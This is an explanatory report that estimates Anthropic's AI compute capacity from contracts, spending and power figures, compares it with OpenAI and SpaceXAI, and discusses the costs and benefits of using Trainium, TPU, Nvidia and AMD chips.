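# Anthropic's total compute capacity and its use of several kinds of chip

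## How is Anthropic's computing power measured, and who supplies it?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Such models run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and the industry calls the chips' computing power "compute". Anthropic needs compute for research, for training new models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. It rents or leases nearly all of its compute. Its suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and a larger number of smaller firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic and sell AI products that compete with Claude.

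Anthropic does not publish a running total of its compute. Outsiders estimate it from company announcements, news reports and, since October 2026, the S-1, the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before listing its shares. The figures come in four units, and none converts precisely into another.

### Gigawatts, chips, H100-equivalents and dollars

Most announcements give computing capacity in gigawatts (GW), a unit of electrical power, because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. *How AI is powered* (2026), Better Data Center Project's study of Anthropic's energy use, equates 9.6 GW with the demand of about 7 million homes, which works out to roughly 730,000 homes per gigawatt.

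A gigawatt figure can refer to IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or to facility power, which includes cooling and electrical losses. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the compute of five AI developers, puts facility power at 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a Louisiana campus that the developer Hut 8 is building for Anthropic's use will draw 330 megawatts (MW) to deliver 245 MW of usable compute. That ratio, 1.35, is in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

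Chip counts avoid that ambiguity but introduce another, because a million chips of one kind can have far more computing power than a million of another. One Nvidia GB200, for example, has almost four times the rated speed of one Amazon Trainium2. To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second (the low-precision arithmetic common in AI work) by that of Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many AI companies use. This gives the chip's value in H100-equivalents, or H100e. The measure is based only on rated speed, so it ignores memory, the network between chips and how much of their rated speed the chips reach in use. The last of these can matter a great deal. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*, a trade-press survey from June 2026, cites reports that Colossus 1, a large Nvidia site, reached only about 11%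 of its rated speed before Anthropic took it over.

Dollars are the least direct measure of computing power. Prices vary with contract length and with how scarce chips are when the parties sign. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX rents about 280,000 H100e to Google for $920 million a month, or around $4.50 per H100e-hour. SemiAnalysis found long-term contracts at $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. Dollar totals also combine many years of obligations. The $900.9 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers almost two decades.

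### A worked conversion

Trainium2 has a rating of 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100. Epoch AI puts its IT power, including its share of the server and other equipment around it, at about 871 watts. The conversion then takes three steps:

- 1,299 ÷ 1,979 = 0.66 H100e per chip
- 1,000,000 W ÷ 871 W = about 1,148 chips per megawatt of IT power
- 1,148 × 0.656 = about 754 H100e per megawatt, or 754,000 per gigawatt

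The same arithmetic gives quite different answers for other chips.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Google TPU (average of recent generations) | – | – | about 1,010,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

A gigawatt of GB200s therefore provides 1.6 times the rated compute of a gigawatt of Trainium2. The gap could be wider if it is unclear whether a gigawatt refers to facility power or IT power. One gigawatt of facility power at an inefficient Trainium2 site could support as little as 440,000 H100e, a little over a third of what one gigawatt of IT power supports in GB200s. The Trainium2 row is uncertain because Amazon has not published official power figures. Epoch AI estimated them and allows for an efficiency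 up to 15% lower or 20% higher.

### Operating or contracted, used or owned

Operating capacity is compute that customers can use today. Contracted capacity is what a supplier has agreed to provide, and in Anthropic's case much of it does not exist yet. Anthropic had contracted about 15 GW by October 2026, but Better Data Center Project could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of that to specific sites.

Epoch AI counts the compute each developer can use, regardless of who owns the chips or whether they are idle at a given moment. TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic therefore count for Anthropic and not for Google's own AI lab. Chips used to sell a developer's models through another company's cloud are harder to assign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude this way, and Epoch AI includes the chips behind those sales, at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, because Anthropic pays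 for them and books all the revenue. It leaves out the chips on which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models before 2026, because OpenAI neither paid for them nor booked the full revenue. This choice may change Epoch AI's estimates for the two companies by 10 to 25%.

### The chips and the contracts

Anthropic's contracts cover four families of chip. Amazon designs Trainium. Google develops its TPU with the chip company Broadcom, and the seventh generation is called Ironwood. Nvidia sells the GPUs that most other AI developers rely on, and Anthropic rents them through several cloud providers. AMD, which also makes GPUs, is due to begin supplying its MI450 series in 2027.

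The companies disclosed the contracts piecemeal. Anthropic announced its current agreement with Amazon in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced the first very large TPU order, and an announcement accompanying Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed the second. Later that month, Quartz (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report with a new figure for Google. AMD published the terms of its deal. Many of the payment and cancellation terms emerged only with the amended S-1, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) analysed in early November.

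| Supplier | Chip | Size | Start | How firm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW, nearly 1 GW of it by end of 2026 | First half of 2026 | Ceiling, with a firm minimum payment | Anthropic, Sean |
| Google Cloud (October 2025) | TPU | Up to 1 million chips, well over 1 GW | 2026 | Chip count is a ceiling; gigawatts are an expectation | Anthropic |
| Google and Broadcom (April 2026) | Next-generation TPU | "Multiple" GW, about 3.5 GW of it through Broadcom | 2027 | Depends on Anthropic's commercial success | Broadcom |
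| Google Cloud (later in April 2026) | TPU | 5 GW over five years | Reports differ | Press report; probably overlaps the two rows above | Quartz |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW | November 2026 | Ceiling, with a firm minimum payment; Anthropic can cancel undelivered blocks | Converge Digest, Sean |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | All of Colossus 1 (over 300 MW) and part of Colossus 2 | May 2026 | Either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Converge Digest, Cape Fear Advisors |
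| AMD | MI450 | Up to 2 GW | First half of 2027, for the first GW | Ceiling, with conditions | AMD, Cape Fear Advisors |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia GPUs | Undisclosed | 2026 | Multi-year contract | Converge Digest |
| Hut 8 and Fluidstack, Louisiana | TPU | 245 MW usable | Second quarter of 2027 | Specific site, not yet operating | Parekh |

Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. In April 2026 Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which draw about 0.87 GW by Epoch AI's figure for power per chip. The "nearly 1 GW" due by the end of the year is therefore probably in addition to those chips, though the announcement's wording is somewhat ambiguous.

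Many of the existing chips are at Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. Its main campus, at New Carlisle in Indiana, opened with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 by the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100e, with a little over 600 MW of IT power, and that it gained about another 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100e. It probably serves Anthropic too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

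Anthropic gets Google's chips, called TPUs, in two ways. Google Cloud (2026) described the capacity due from 2027 as partly a cloud service and partly TPUs supplied through Broadcom. TPUs supplied through Broadcom can be installed outside Google's buildings, which is how Hut 8's campus in Louisiana is getting them.

Unlike Anthropic's other compute deals, the SpaceX rental provided a large block of compute almost at once. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, through its merger with the AI developer xAI, now SpaceXAI. Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The arrangement has since grown. Cape Fear Advisors found two agreements in the amended S-1, worth about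 $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Neither side can give notice until those periods end, so Anthropic could not lose any of this capacity through the notice clause before about the start of April. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to be the one to leave, since the capacity is expensive and Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term supply. That forecast is a guess about intentions, and it assumes the replacements arrive on time.

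Some of this capacity may arrive late or not at all. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late. AMD's commitment depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms, and BTW Media points out that the deal doesn't specify a number of chips. Among the smaller providers, Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the contract with Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure its building. Parekh also lists Riot Platforms, IREN and TeraWulf, current or former bitcoin miners that are attractive mainly because they already hold rights to grid power.

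### Anthropic Direct

Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns in the S-1 that they could put those needs first. It has responded with a programme called Anthropic Direct, which lets it get compute without going through the large clouds. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), outside partners secure the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute it needs on five-year terms.

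The other attraction is timing. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explains that Anthropic commits to the building early and to the chips later, once it has a better idea of its needs. A site leased today can take whichever of the four chip families is available when construction finishes. The drawback is that some of the power and facility contracts run for 20 years and will outlast several generations of chip.

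The first Anthropic Direct site began operating in 2026, and the S-1 names Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud company, as a developer and operator. In August Macquarie (2026) announced another vehicle, Theseus Infrastructure, through which its funds and the Singaporean investor GIC will own purpose-built data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic still depends partly on the large cloud companies. Google designs the TPUs that go into such buildings, and some of Anthropic's cloud and chip suppliers have provided capital or credit for the build-out.

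### Why the contracts do not give a current total

The headline figures add up to 17.8 GW, but that total does not correspond to any actual amount of compute. It combines 5 GW for Amazon; 1, 3.5 and 5 GW for the three Google announcements; 1 GW for Microsoft; 2 GW for AMD; and 0.3 GW for Colossus 1.

The Google figures are the hardest to add up. Tom's Hardware treats the 3.5 GW as additional to the first gigawatt, but sources differ on how the later 5 GW relates to these amounts. Quartz says it builds on the agreement with Broadcom, BTW Media describes it as the capacity that Google and Broadcom will deploy from 2027, and The Next Web includes in it up to a million Ironwood TPUs, which appears to be the order of October 2025. If the 5 GW includes both earlier amounts, as The Next Web's account suggests, Google's total is about 5 GW. If it includes only the 3.5 GW, the total is about 6 GW,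 and if there is no overlap, it is 9.5 GW. The 5 GW and 6 GW totals fit the wording better, and they bring the overall sum for Anthropic down to between 13 and 15 GW, close to the 15 GW that it had reportedly contracted.

Even a corrected sum would consist mostly of future capacity. Of the amounts above, only about 2.3 GW has a stated date before 2027, plus whatever Microsoft delivers in its first weeks and the rented part of Colossus 2. The sum also leaves out older contracts, including whatever covered the million Trainium2 chips already running in April. Amounts given as "up to" are maximums. Amazon's 5 GW, for example, comes from an agreement that covers ten years and includes chips Amazon has yet to deploy. The firm part of that agreement is a minimum payment of $110 billion, which Anthropic owes even if it uses less.

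Site announcements also lead to double counting. The Louisiana campus can appear as 330 MW in Hut 8's plans, as a Fluidstack lease and as part of Broadcom's gigawatts of TPUs. In June 2026, Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, launched a financing platform with more than 1 GW for Anthropic. Converge Digest expects the platform to supply much of the hardware for Fluidstack's campuses in Texas and New York.

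## How much compute does Anthropic have, and how does that compare with OpenAI and xAI?

Anthropic probably had about 1.4 GW of operating capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. That was about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and nearly twice that of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Most of the recent forecasts put Anthropic's capacity at around 5 GW by the end of 2026. These figures are outside estimates, and the most detailed come from a model that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

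### The end of 2024, from spending

Nobody has published a power figure for Anthropic's compute in 2024, so Epoch AI started from the company's spending. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was growing so fast, the rate at the end of 2024 would have been above that year's average. Epoch AI estimated it by fitting a growth curve to the two annual totals. Steady growth would give a rate of about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed that growth sped up somewhat during 2025, which lowers the rate at the start of that year to $3.58 billion.

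The next step needs a price. A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, thanks to multi-year discounts and cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, although its bill may also have covered more than chips. Epoch AI settled on $1.95 per H100e-hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

- $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e

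Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the true figure being between 145,000 and 298,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from the price, which could reasonably be anywhere from about $1.50 to $2.50.

### The end of 2025, from power

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, sent its investors a memo arguing that it had a large and growing lead in compute. OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

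Epoch AI took the 1.4 GW to be IT power and modeled it as uncertain, with a median of 1,377 MW and a 90% interval of 992 to 1,889 MW. It then estimated the mix of chips, since that affects how much compute each megawatt supports. It inferred from the size of Project Rainier that Trainium2 drew about 52% of the power. It treated Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs as a single group because the two fleets have similar power efficiency.

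- Trainium2: 52% of the power, at about 754 H100e per MW, plus a 1% upward adjustment
- Nvidia GPUs and TPUs: 48% of the power, at about 977 H100e per MW
- Average for the fleet: about 865 H100e per MW
- 1,377 MW × 865 = about 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, so the chip mix matters less than the power figure, which accounts for most of the uncertainty. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure for Anthropic because it was trying to persuade investors that it was ahead. Neither Kim nor Quartz, which also covered the memo, explains how OpenAI arrived at the figure. Epoch AI widened its range to allow for bias, and the bottom of the range also covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power.

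Project Rainier provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate, whose chip mix implies that Anthropic's whole fleet had about 820,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Rainier's Indiana campus had roughly 700,000 of them, and the Amazon site in Mississippi could easily supply the rest. Anthropic's April 2026 figure of more than a million is also consistent with the estimate, because the Indiana campus was still expanding. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, so the estimate would give Anthropic just under 60% of them, a plausible share for by far the largest outside customer.

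However, all of this evidence concerns Trainium. It makes a total far below 1 GW unlikely, but it provides little information about the other half of the fleet, the Nvidia GPUs and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

Anthropic's spending provides a rough check on the estimates of its total capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. For 1.19 million H100e, that comes to about $1.15 per H100e per hour. This is slightly below the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found in long-term contracts for Nvidia GPUs, as expected for a fleet with many cheaper chips. A fleet of 842,000 H100e would imply about $1.63 an hour, just above those prices, so the check does not rule out the low end of the capacity estimates.

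### Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI's figure is more reliable. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for three successive years, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that it had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, was close, at 1.64 million. SpaceXAI's figure is the most precise of the three because most of its compute was at two well-documented sites.

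| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e, end of 2024 | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) |
| H100e, end of 2025 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 0.62–0.64 million |
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | – |
| Cloud spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | – |

Epoch AI's methodology page gives SpaceXAI's 2025 figure as 635,000, while its launch post, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), gives 615,000. The launch post also covers two laboratories inside larger companies, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million H100e and Meta Superintelligence Labs at about 1 million. With these two included, Anthropic ranked third of five by median estimate, although the ranges for DeepMind and Meta are very wide.

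Anthropic had 74% as much power as OpenAI and 68% as many H100e. The compute ratio is lower because Trainium2 provides less compute per megawatt than Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that made up much of OpenAI's new capacity in 2025. Anthropic's cloud spending for the year, though, was only 42% of OpenAI's.

Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for that last gap. Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, its Trainium and TPU chips may have cost less, its chips may have used more power for the same work, or the power and spending figures may follow different accounting rules. The difference in power efficiency explains only the drop from 74% to 68%.

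The explanation with the best independent support is that much of the capacity arrived late in the year. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres by satellite, reported that Amazon was finishing three campuses for Anthropic, with more than 1.3 GW of IT capacity between them. It thought the campuses were not yet earning Amazon any meaningful revenue (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon's AI Resurgence*). If so, several hundred megawatts in the year-end power figure added to Anthropic's bill only in the last few months of the year. The jump in spending to $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly half the total for 2025, also suggests that capacity arrived late.

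The same article predicted that the largest campus would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that the campus did not reach about that number until around the middle of 2026, assuming the chips added that year were also Trainium2.

Epoch AI's total for OpenAI leaves out Microsoft chips that might have added up to 25%. If they added the full 25%, Anthropic's compute would be about 55% of OpenAI's rather than 68%.

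The other concerns growth. The table appears to show Anthropic rising from 54% of OpenAI's compute to 68% in a year, but the 2024 estimate for Anthropic is based on spending and the one for OpenAI on power. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from spending too, it got 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, which would put Anthropic at 41%. Anthropic was catching up on either basis, but how fast is much less certain.

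### Why Stargate and Colossus are not equivalent to Anthropic's total

Anthropic's total capacity is a fleet rented from many suppliers in many places, so the comparable figures for OpenAI and xAI are those for their whole fleets. News coverage often compares it instead with Stargate, a building programme for OpenAI, or Colossus, a pair of SpaceX sites.

OpenAI had more compute overall than Anthropic in 2025, because it relied less on Stargate than Anthropic did on Project Rainier and rented much of its capacity elsewhere. Comparing only flagship sites would instead put Anthropic ahead. In September 2026 the only operating Stargate campus was the one Oracle runs in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI rated it less powerful than Rainier's campus in Indiana.

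Some of Colossus's chips could be counted twice because SpaceX rents them to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e, all used by SpaceXAI. By the middle of 2026 they had about 1.4 million, but SpaceX had rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that this left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, and possibly less, since Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. From October, Google's rental reduced SpaceXAI's share by about another 280,000. Including Colossus 1 in both SpaceXAI's total and Anthropic's would double count an amount equal to almost a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

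The problem will grow if SpaceX builds as fast as it intends. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) forecasts that the company will have 2 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10 GW a year later. Its revenue forecast assumes that SpaceX rents out half of the capacity it adds in 2027, and some of that could well go to Anthropic or OpenAI. SpaceX's capacity is therefore becoming a poor guide to how much compute its own AI lab can use.

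### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI each had 2 to 2.5 GW. He calculated that if Anthropic kept adding $6 billion of annual revenue each month for ten months, it would have to spend roughly $40 billion more a year on compute to serve those customers. He put the rent for a gigawatt at about $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need another 4 GW even if its compute for research and training did not grow. Patel thought that much capacity would be hard to find, but that Anthropic could reach 5 or 6 GW by the end of the year, with OpenAI slightly higher.

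That was partly a forecast of need. The OpenAI memo in April gave much lower figures for Anthropic, of 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027. In August, Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* said that both companies would end the year above 5 GW, after OpenAI began it with 2 GW and Anthropic with slightly less. In October, *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Measured AI, a newsletter on AI construction, projected 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and more than 15 GW for 2028.

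| Date | Forecaster | Anthropic, end of 2026 | Anthropic, end of 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Patel | 5–6 GW | – | Slightly above Anthropic at end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | 3–4 GW | 7–8 GW | "Low double-digit" GW in 2027, 30 GW by 2030 |
| August 2026 | Patel | Above 5 GW | – | Above 5 GW at end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | Measured AI | 5 GW | 9.5 GW | – |

New supply probably explains much of the difference between April and August. OpenAI wrote its memo in the same week that Anthropic announced its TPU deal with Google and Broadcom. The Amazon agreement, which promised nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, and the SpaceX rental came later. If OpenAI anticipated neither, adding the Amazon capacity and 0.3 GW for Colossus 1 would raise its range to about 4.3 to 5.3 GW. If it had already allowed for all of the Amazon capacity, the range would rise only to 3.3 to 4.3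 GW.

Different definitions may explain some of the remaining gap. Patel counts the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude, and it is unclear whether OpenAI counted them. Patel's forecast hardly changed between March and August, but by August signed contracts supported a target that had looked difficult in March.

It is still hard to tell whether Anthropic will have 5 GW at the end of December. The latest spending data come from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, in which Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and compares its fourfold annual growth with OpenAI's threefold. That is close to $40 billion a year, which would pay for about 2.7 to 4 GW at the $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt that Patel quoted in August. The true average for the quarter may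 have been lower, because the SpaceX rental costs far more per gigawatt. In that case, Anthropic would need to add well over 1 GW between late summer and the end of the year. Amazon's Trainium3 chips and Microsoft's first GPUs were both due in those months, so 5 GW is possible, but a delay at either supplier could push it into 2027.

The forecasts for 2027 differ more than they appear to. Patel gave no figure for Anthropic alone but expected it and OpenAI to take 40 to 50% of the compute added worldwide that year. If 50 GW were added, the figure Patel used as an illustration, the two companies would gain 20 to 25 GW between them. An even split would bring Anthropic's total to 15 GW or more, far above Measured AI's forecast of 9.5 GW.

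The evidence from specific sites favours the lower figure. Better Data Center Project tied 5.9 to 9.6 GW to specific sites and expects that capacity to be running in 2028. To have 9.5 GW a year earlier, Anthropic would need almost all of those sites to finish early, or additional sites that nobody has yet identified. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five sites that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use, with a total of 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Even if all five opened in 2027, they would supply only about a third of the increase that Measured AI projects for that year.

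OpenAI's target of 30 GW by 2030 is much less definite. When it sent the memo, OpenAI had identified about 8 GW, and Kim's source said that it could see where another 14 GW might come from, which left 8 GW to find. The target is not comparable with the 15 GW that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026, which is a total of signed agreements rather than an ambition for a particular year. Better Data Center Project cites analysts who expect Anthropic to secure 30 GW by 2030 as well.

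### Fleet size and the size of a training run

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

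Anthropic's fleet of 1.19 million H100e could perform 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about 12 hours at full rated speed. At a third of that speed, which is closer to what chips achieve in practice, it would take about a day and a half. No training run would use the whole fleet, which consists of different chips in different places, but a tenth of it could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over two weeks at the lower speed.

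The disclosure covers most of the models, but not all. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Vladimir Nesov replies that the wording still allows Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded 10²⁶.

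Serving customers does not account for most of the remaining compute either. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of that went to serving Claude users. Most went to research and development, which includes much besides the final training of released models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

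## Does running on several kinds of chip help or hinder Anthropic?

Using several kinds of chip has probably helped Anthropic on balance, mainly because the company could get capacity from almost any supplier while chips were scarce. The claimed savings are plausible but hard to check. But Anthropic has to write and test much of its software separately for each kind of chip, and two of the faults that reached its customers in 2025 were specific to one kind.

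### How the chips differ

A chip running an AI model has to do arithmetic and also fetch the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. The speed at which it can fetch them is its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic intensity is the chip's operations per second divided by the bytes its memory can deliver per second. For Trainium2, using 16-bit numbers:

- 667 trillion operations ÷ 2.9 trillion bytes = about 230 operations per byte

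*Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) gives a more exact figure of 225.9, compared with 300 to 560 for Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's H100 and GB200.

Workloads also differ in how much arithmetic they need per byte of data fetched from memory. If a task needs fewer operations per byte than the chip can perform, memory limits its speed and some of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. This often happens when a model writes an answer, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must fetch weights again for each one. Training and reading a prompt need more arithmetic per byte because the model processes many tokens together. Reinforcement learning is closer to writing answers, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Trainium2 is therefore better suited to generating text and to reinforcement learning than to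 the first, arithmetic-heavy stage of training.

Trainium2 has lower rated specifications than the GB200. Ontiveros and colleagues list the GB200 at 2,500 trillion operations a second, 3.7 times Trainium2's rate, and 8 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth, 2.8 times Trainium2's. The gap is smaller per unit of power. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, a gigawatt of GB200s has 60% more rated compute than a gigawatt of Trainium2 but only about 15% more memory bandwidth.

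The chips also connect to one another differently. Large models are spread over many chips, which constantly exchange results. Trainium2 chips and TPUs have direct links to their neighbours in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, so a message to a distant chip has to pass through others. Nvidia's GPUs connect through switches, which let any GPU in the group reach any other without passing through another GPU.

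| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte | Chips in one fast group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 667 trillion | 2.9 TB/s | 226 | Up to 64, direct links |
| Trainium3 | 667 trillion | About 4.9 TB/s | About 135 | 64 or 144 in the main versions, switches |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 trillion | 8 TB/s | About 310 | 72, switches |
| Google TPU | – | – | About 560 (v6e) | About 8,000, direct links |
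| AMD MI455X | – | 23.3 TB/s | – | 72, switches |

Switches suit "mixture of experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network that may be on any chip in the group. Amazon added switches to Trainium3 because they perform better on such models and cost less for the same work, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). Google instead links its chips directly, which allows much larger groups.

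### How model design ties a laboratory to its chips

Dylan Patel thinks these differences now influence the models themselves. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast recorded the day Anthropic released Fable, he said OpenAI's models are much sparser than Anthropic's, meaning each token uses a smaller fraction of the model. A model's sparsity, the size of its experts and the way it handles attention all affect which chips run it well. His public example is DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that has experts sized for Nvidia's Hopper chips and runs badly on TPUs. He said that, given where the designs are heading, TPUs could be a terrible choice for OpenAI and GPUs a terrible choice for training Anthropic's models.

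Neither company publishes its designs, so Patel's view is an informed outsider's judgement. If Patel is right, Anthropic's chips are only partly interchangeable. Moving a model to a chip it was not designed for reduces performance and takes programming time, and designing for several chips at once means compromising on each. Patel still credits Anthropic with tuning its models and software well enough to use several.

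### The case for several suppliers

The best-supported benefit of using several kinds of chip is more supply. Trainium2 accounted for about half of the power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. When SpaceX offered a large block of Nvidia GPUs in May 2026, Anthropic could use them almost immediately because Claude already ran on Nvidia hardware. A company tied to Nvidia could not have used Project Rainier's Trainium2 chips, and one tied to TPUs could not have used the Nvidia GPUs at Colossus.

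Using several kinds of chip was not the only way to get compute, though. OpenAI ended 2025 with more compute than Anthropic, much of it from Nvidia, but its far larger cloud budget let it compete for the chips in highest demand. Anthropic had less to spend, which gave it more reason to accept what Ontiveros and colleagues called a largely unproven chip.

The evidence on cost is weaker. Based on rated speeds, Trainium2 is cheaper than a GB200 for arithmetic only if an hour of it costs less than 27% as much, and for memory bandwidth only if it costs less than 36% as much. Between those two thresholds, Trainium2 would be cheaper for generating text and more expensive for heavy training. Ontiveros and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with Nvidia well ahead on the cost of training arithmetic and Trainium2 highly competitive on the cost of tokens and of bandwidth.

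SemiAnalysis also estimates that a TPUv7, Google's Ironwood chip, costs its owner 44% less per chip-hour than a GB200, counting hardware, power and operation. Anthropic pays Google's rental price, which presumably includes a profit, so it probably saves less. The lower hourly cost is also a saving only if the TPU does a similar amount of work per hour.

Claims from chip vendors and investment firms need even more caution. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, reports recent deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt a year and forecasts that custom chips could be cheaper. The closest thing to a check on Anthropic's actual costs is the estimate of about $1.15 per H100e-hour for its whole fleet. That is below long-term prices for Nvidia GPUs, but the saving depends on an uncertain estimate of the fleet's size.

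Anthropic can also match each job to the chip that does it best. It says in the S-1 that it has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that chooses which work to run on which chips across its cloud providers. Forlini reports that the system covers Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and took years of investment. Anthropic says the system lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

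Outsiders have given conflicting accounts of which chips Anthropic uses for training and which for inference. In September 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues believed that Google Cloud handled most of Anthropic's inference and that Amazon's new campuses were for training. In the later Sequoia Capital podcast, Patel, who co-wrote that article, said nearly the opposite, that Anthropic trained mostly on TPUs and served customers largely from Trainium and GPUs. Anthropic may have moved the work as the Trainium campuses opened, which would be good evidence of flexibility, or one of the accounts may have been wrong.

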